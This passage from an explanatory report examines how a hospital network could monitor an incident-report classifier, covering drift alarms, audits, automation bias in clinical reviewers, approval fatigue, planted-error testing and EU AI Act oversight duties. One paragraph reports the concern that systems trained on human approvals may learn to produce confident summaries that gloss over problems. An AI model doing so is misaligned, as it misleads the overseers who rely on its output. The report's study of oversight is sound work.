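Suppose 2,000 new reports arrive each week and 10% of them involve a medication error. The model then flags 13.5% of reports on average, and an alarm set at three standard errors goes off if the share flagged in a week is below 11.2% or above 15.8%.

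| What changes | Share flagged | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A new form makes the model miss half of all errors | 9.5% | Yes |
| Medication errors rise from 10% to 15% of reports | 17.8% | Yes |
| The model misses 30% of errors and wrongly flags 7.2% of other reports | 13.5% | No |

An alarm can mean either that the model is failing or that errors have really risen, and two faults that cancel out don't trigger it. The limits have to be wide because the network checks them every week. With ordinary 95% limits, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with 13% for limits of three standard errors.

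Only labels can show that the model itself has become worse. The company in Tsymbalov's study uses a classifier to sort customers' support messages into about 250 categories, and people check some of its predictions every day. Several annotators label the same message, and their label counts only if they agree. This removes careless labels but also the hardest messages, so the measured accuracy is probably too high.

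Each week, the hospital network could read 50 randomly chosen reports that the model marked "no", which would take under two hours. Normally, a month's sample of 200 reports would contain about two misses, meaning reports that should have been marked "yes". If a new form made the model miss half of all medication errors, the sample would contain about eleven. Detecting the change this way takes a month, so the network should also read an extra sample whenever it knows something has changed, such as the form.

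### Stopping, relabelling and reprocessing

When an alarm goes off, the network should stop releasing new labels and send urgent reports to pharmacists. It then has to label a random sample of recent reports to find out what changed. If medication errors have become more common but reports are written as before, correcting the probabilities and resetting the threshold may be enough. If staff now write differently, the model needs new training examples. If the codebook or the pharmacists' reading of it was wrong, the old training labels need correcting too, because adding new ones to them would train the model on two different rules.

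The cause also determines how much to reprocess. If the form changed, the network can rerun only the reports filed since the change, but if the pharmacists mislabelled missed doses, it has to rerun the whole archive. The computing would be quick, since half a million reports would take just over an hour at the speed of Hudson and colleagues' discharge-summary model.

The network can reprocess reports only if it has kept the originals and, as with the training labels, a record of how each label was produced. For the model's labels, that record must include the model's probability and the threshold. The network should also keep the old labels, because comparing them with the new ones shows which labels changed and which published figures need correcting. If the hospital's total rises from 40,000 to 50,000, a manager needs to know that the increase comes from 10,000 missed doses the old model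 didn't count, not from a sudden decline in safety.

If managers moved a pharmacist away from a ward because the old labels made it look safe, new labels won't undo the errors that followed. This is a reason to audit the first 20,000 reports before processing the rest of the archive, and to delay decisions about particular wards until the audit is complete.

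## How well people oversee automated output

The fifth premise also depends on people noticing the model's errors. At the hospital network, these people might be pharmacists who approve labels before release, auditors who check a sample, or managers who read the totals. To catch a wrong label, they need information that doesn't come from the model, such as the report itself or the patient's drug chart. They also need time to read it, the skill to judge it, and the authority to change the label or stop the system. A pharmacist with ten seconds per label has time to read little more than the model's answer, and so can't check it against the report or the chart.

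Laws that call for human oversight often leave such conditions vague. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that this vagueness could undermine efforts to design systems that people can supervise, or to evaluate whether people do supervise them.

### Experienced readers and wrong advice

Automation bias affects specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

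| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to advice presented as AI output, not how often a real product would mislead them.

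*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study of mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases, so the problem is older than current AI.

### A heart-sound model that got steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) staged the failure of a model that people had learned to trust. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the model's advice, after reading that it had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

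The researchers set the advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken. Half the participants saw the advice before they answered. The other half answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer, a technique called cognitive forcing.

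The accuracy of the final answers fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Since all the advice in the last block was wrong, participants must have ended up agreeing with it 42% of the time. The unaided answers of the group that answered first showed no significant decline, so the recordings hadn't become harder. In each of the last three blocks, participants with advice did better than the model but worse than people working unaided.

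Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants who answered first also lost confidence in their unaided answers, even though these were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the model.

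In the last block, participants who decided first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the others. With 24 people in each group, the true gap could be anything from 2 points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against it, so this is only weak evidence that deciding first does harm. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, veterinary radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds. They were specialists, whereas participants in the heart-sound study rated their own skill at listening to hearts as average, which may explain the difference. However, experience made no measurable difference within the heart-sound study.

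The failure was also faster and more complete than most real ones, and participants had no other information about the patient. Schlicker and colleagues can't separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched picture. But the group that answered first saw the picture before the advice, and its unaided accuracy held up, so the advice is the more likely cause.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

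In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people defer to any suggestion, whoever makes it. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers graded one piece of student work, which contained five answers already marked right or wrong and came with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 for teachers who saw four right answers and 2 for those who saw one. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI system.

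| Suggested grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average error left, "colleague" | Average error left, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

With the AI label, teachers left 0.30 points (22%) more of the harsh error uncorrected, after adjustment for differences between them. The label made no significant difference for the lenient grade, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as 0.30 points in either direction.

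The suggested grade's stated source mattered less than teachers' overall failure to correct it. The suggestion was three points off, and about half of that error or more remained in teachers' grades even when they thought the suggestion came from a colleague. They could have worked out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. No group graded the same work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error the suggestion caused.

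Goulas and colleagues attribute the extra deference to teachers' belief that a harsh AI grader was competent. This explanation is shaky because teachers rated the human grader as more able in both situations and gave these ratings only after grading. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. A hospital shouldn't assume that the pharmacists most confident with technology will be its best reviewers. It should also measure how often reviewers catch misses separately from how often they catch false alarms, since they may be much better at one than the other.

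### Rare errors and approval fatigue

Reviewers in these experiments often saw wrong suggestions, but at the hospital only about 1.2% of the model's "no" labels are wrong. A pharmacist who spent a full day reading 240 of them would see about three wrong ones. A pharmacist who approved all 240 without reading them would still be right almost 99% of the time, so a supervisor can learn almost nothing from the approval rate about whether a reviewer is paying attention.

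A change in the error rate is also hard for one person to notice. Suppose a new form makes the model miss half of all medication errors. The 240 reports would then contain about 13 misses instead of three. A reviewer who caught 45% of them, roughly what the very experienced radiologists managed, would find six instead of one, and might attribute the increase to chance. Adding up corrections from the whole team would give much stronger evidence. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect such failures, because they can track patterns across many cases.

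After enough approval requests, people also stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this approval fatigue among people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps and ask for permission along the way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes people starting to rubber-stamp decisions when they must approve every one at high volume. It adds that watching for exceptions is not a safe alternative, because vigilance fades.

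Some of this evidence is programmers' accounts of their own boredom, from which we can't tell how many errors they missed. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a more concrete case, a news report that several contractors had lost their jobs grading answers for OpenAI because they used AI to do the grading.

Automation bias can also make an audit look cleaner than it should. If auditors can see the model's label and catch only a share *r* of the misses they read, a sample of *n* "no" reports in which they find none gives an upper limit on misses of about

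3/(*rn*)

instead of 3/*n*. With 300 reports and an *r* of 0.45, the limit is 2.2% instead of 1%. Across 450,000 "no" reports, nearly 10,000 medication errors could remain undetected instead of 4,500. The network can avoid this by hiding the model's labels from its auditors.

### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation undermines the people who are supposed to step in when it fails. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, operators lose skill and awareness of the situation as the system becomes more capable, which leaves them least prepared for the rare emergencies in which it needs their help.

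Mitchell and colleagues think that the same applies to AI agents, and describe how the damage could build up. People who delegate a task get less practice at weighing evidence and know less about what the system is doing, so they become less careful about what they approve. If developers train the next system on those approvals, it may get better at producing output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries that gloss over problems.

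The evidence for lasting skill loss is weaker than the argument for it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, but brain connectivity doesn't measure whether someone can still catch a mistake. Schlicker and colleagues cite an observational study of colonoscopy, which is closer to the hospital's situation and reports a risk that doctors lose skill after working with AI.

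Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This reply is less convincing for the hospital's classifier, which gives each report one label without waiting for approval. The hospital's pharmacists will probably still be able to recognise a tenfold overdose after a year away from labelling. They are more likely to forget the codebook's rules for borderline cases, and colleagues who join later will never have learned them.

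### Reviewers who improve results, and reviewers who overcorrect

People sometimes improve on a model. In the heart-sound study, participants outperformed the failing model in every block after the first. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, report a similar advantage for human leadership when teams assessed whether social science research could be reproduced, but teams with AI assistance did no better than teams without it.

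Reviewers can make a good model's output worse. In the first block of the heart-sound study, the model was right 90% of the time and the participants who received its advice were right 81.5% of the time, so they must have overruled some correct advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and gained nothing from them on average. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped. Patient information that the AI lacked did improve their performance.

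In the paper's 2023 version, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the AI than to a person with AI advice, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, goes further, arguing against human oversight as a general prescription. People often mistake hard cases for easy ones, so they follow AI advice least when it would help most. Himmelreich therefore recommends that people who know this about themselves commit in advance to deferring to the AI.

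Reviewers both overtrust and undertrust automated suggestions because they can't tell which ones are wrong. If they committed to always deferring to the model, they would stop rejecting correct suggestions but would accept every wrong one. In the heart-sound study, this would have raised accuracy to 90% in the first block and cut it to zero in the last. Always deferring is therefore safe only if someone independently checks that the model still works.

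Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion supports using a confidence threshold at the hospital, provided that pharmacists read the reports that fall below it without seeing the model's label. The pharmacists still wouldn't see reports of missed doses that the model confidently labels "no".

### What the remedies have behind them

The remedy with the best support is a blind second reading, in which a second person labels the report without seeing the model's answer and a third settles any disagreement. In cognitive forcing, by contrast, the same person may abandon a correct first answer after seeing wrong advice. In the last three blocks of the heart-sound study, participants' unaided answers were more accurate than their final ones. Second opinions also improved recall in Cormack and Grossman's simulated searches. A second reading doesn't work if the second reader shares the habits of the first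 reader or the model.

A network can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding reports with deliberately wrong labels to those awaiting approval. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers who miss these planted errors should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, wants executives to have such figures before they describe human review as a safeguard. Neither tests whether planting errors makes reviewers more careful. However, the method has a good record for measuring detection, since Dratsch and colleagues, Schlicker and colleagues, and Beck and colleagues all used deliberately wrong suggestions.

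Measuring the catch rate reliably requires many planted errors. If a pharmacist catches 14 of 20, the true rate could be between 46% and 88%. If the team catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. The planted errors should include missed doses labelled "no", because reviewers who shared the original pharmacists' habit would reveal it by accepting nearly all of them. The network also has to remove the planted errors before it counts anything. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the results to judge staff. Reviewers who know that their scores count may learn to recognise planted errors instead of reading more carefully.

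Review times are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. But Pizzorno also got faster at reviewing, at least partly because his parser was improving. Falling review times therefore don't prove that attention has slipped, but they are a reason to plant some errors and check whether the reviewer catches them.

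Pharmacists' time is better spent reviewing fewer reports more thoroughly. Spending ten seconds on each of 500,000 labels would take almost 1,400 hours, and many of the reports can't be read in ten seconds. In the same time, pharmacists could read nearly 42,000 reports properly. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price to have experts spot-check medical AI or audit random samples over time, rather than rely on overextended clinicians. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the kind of review to the stakes and requiring approval of individual decisions only when they exceed a set value or affect vulnerable people. For example, if the hospital plans to contact affected patients, someone should read each report first.

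The case for rotation and enforced breaks rests on general evidence about fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, but offer no trial showing that this helps people catch more errors. Rotation costs little, and it can help the network notice when one pharmacist rejects far more labels than another on similar reports.

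The evidence for regular unaided practice is similarly limited. Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) argue in *Chest auscultation* that doctors can keep their listening skills if they compare the machine's interpretation with what they hear themselves. Their paper is an essay, and it is still unclear how much practice a reviewer needs. Pharmacists can get this practice from work the hospital should be doing anyway. If they read the weekly sample of 50 "no" reports with the model's labels hidden, they practise applying the codebook and independently check the model in the same two hours. The network has to pay for those hours and protect them when wards are busy.

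### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates both training labels and oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to use training, validation and test data that meet quality criteria, which cover how developers annotate and label the data and what they assume the data measure. Developers must also look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. For systems built without training a model, the criteria apply only to the test data.

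Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26(2) adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, advises hospitals to name qualified staff who have the power and technical means to switch off each high-risk system.

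None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards that developers would use to comply were late. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III | Employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
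| Part of products covered by Annex I | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review reports that the Annex III duties would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the new start date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives both dates.

The hospital's model probably falls outside both groups as long as managers use it only to count incidents. If they used its labels to assess individual nurses, it could become a high-risk employment system. The July amendment may help the network even if its model is not high-risk. It extends to other systems a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. The network could then check whether the model misses medication errors more often for some groups of patients.

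Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. In the heart-sound study, every participant could override the model on every recording, but most never noticed that it had failed. One of the researchers behind the teacher experiment complains in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people tend to assume oversight works instead of testing it.

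### Who takes the blame

Critics say that a duty of human oversight can turn the reviewer into a scapegoat. Neely describes an untested review step as a signature, and points out that the person who signs is left accountable for the machine's mistakes. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. McClune argues that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system, but that the systems penalise that person. At the hospital, a pharmacist might approve 240 labels in a day and miss one that conceals a dangerous error, and the records would then show that a qualified person had checked it.

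The Act, however, puts its duties on organisations. The developer has to build a system that people can oversee, and the hospital has to provide the training, authority and support. Schlicker and colleagues also want hospitals and developers to share accountability, and Mitchell and colleagues would remove output targets that discourage careful review. The text of the law answers the criticism, but it doesn't stop a manager from disciplining the pharmacist, or a hospital from appointing a nominal reviewer who gets ten seconds per label.

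Testing reviewers with planted errors would give the pharmacist some protection. If reviewers catch 45% of wrong labels in the network's own tests, under the conditions it has set, the network has no good reason to treat one missed label as personal negligence, and it can't claim that human review made the output safe.
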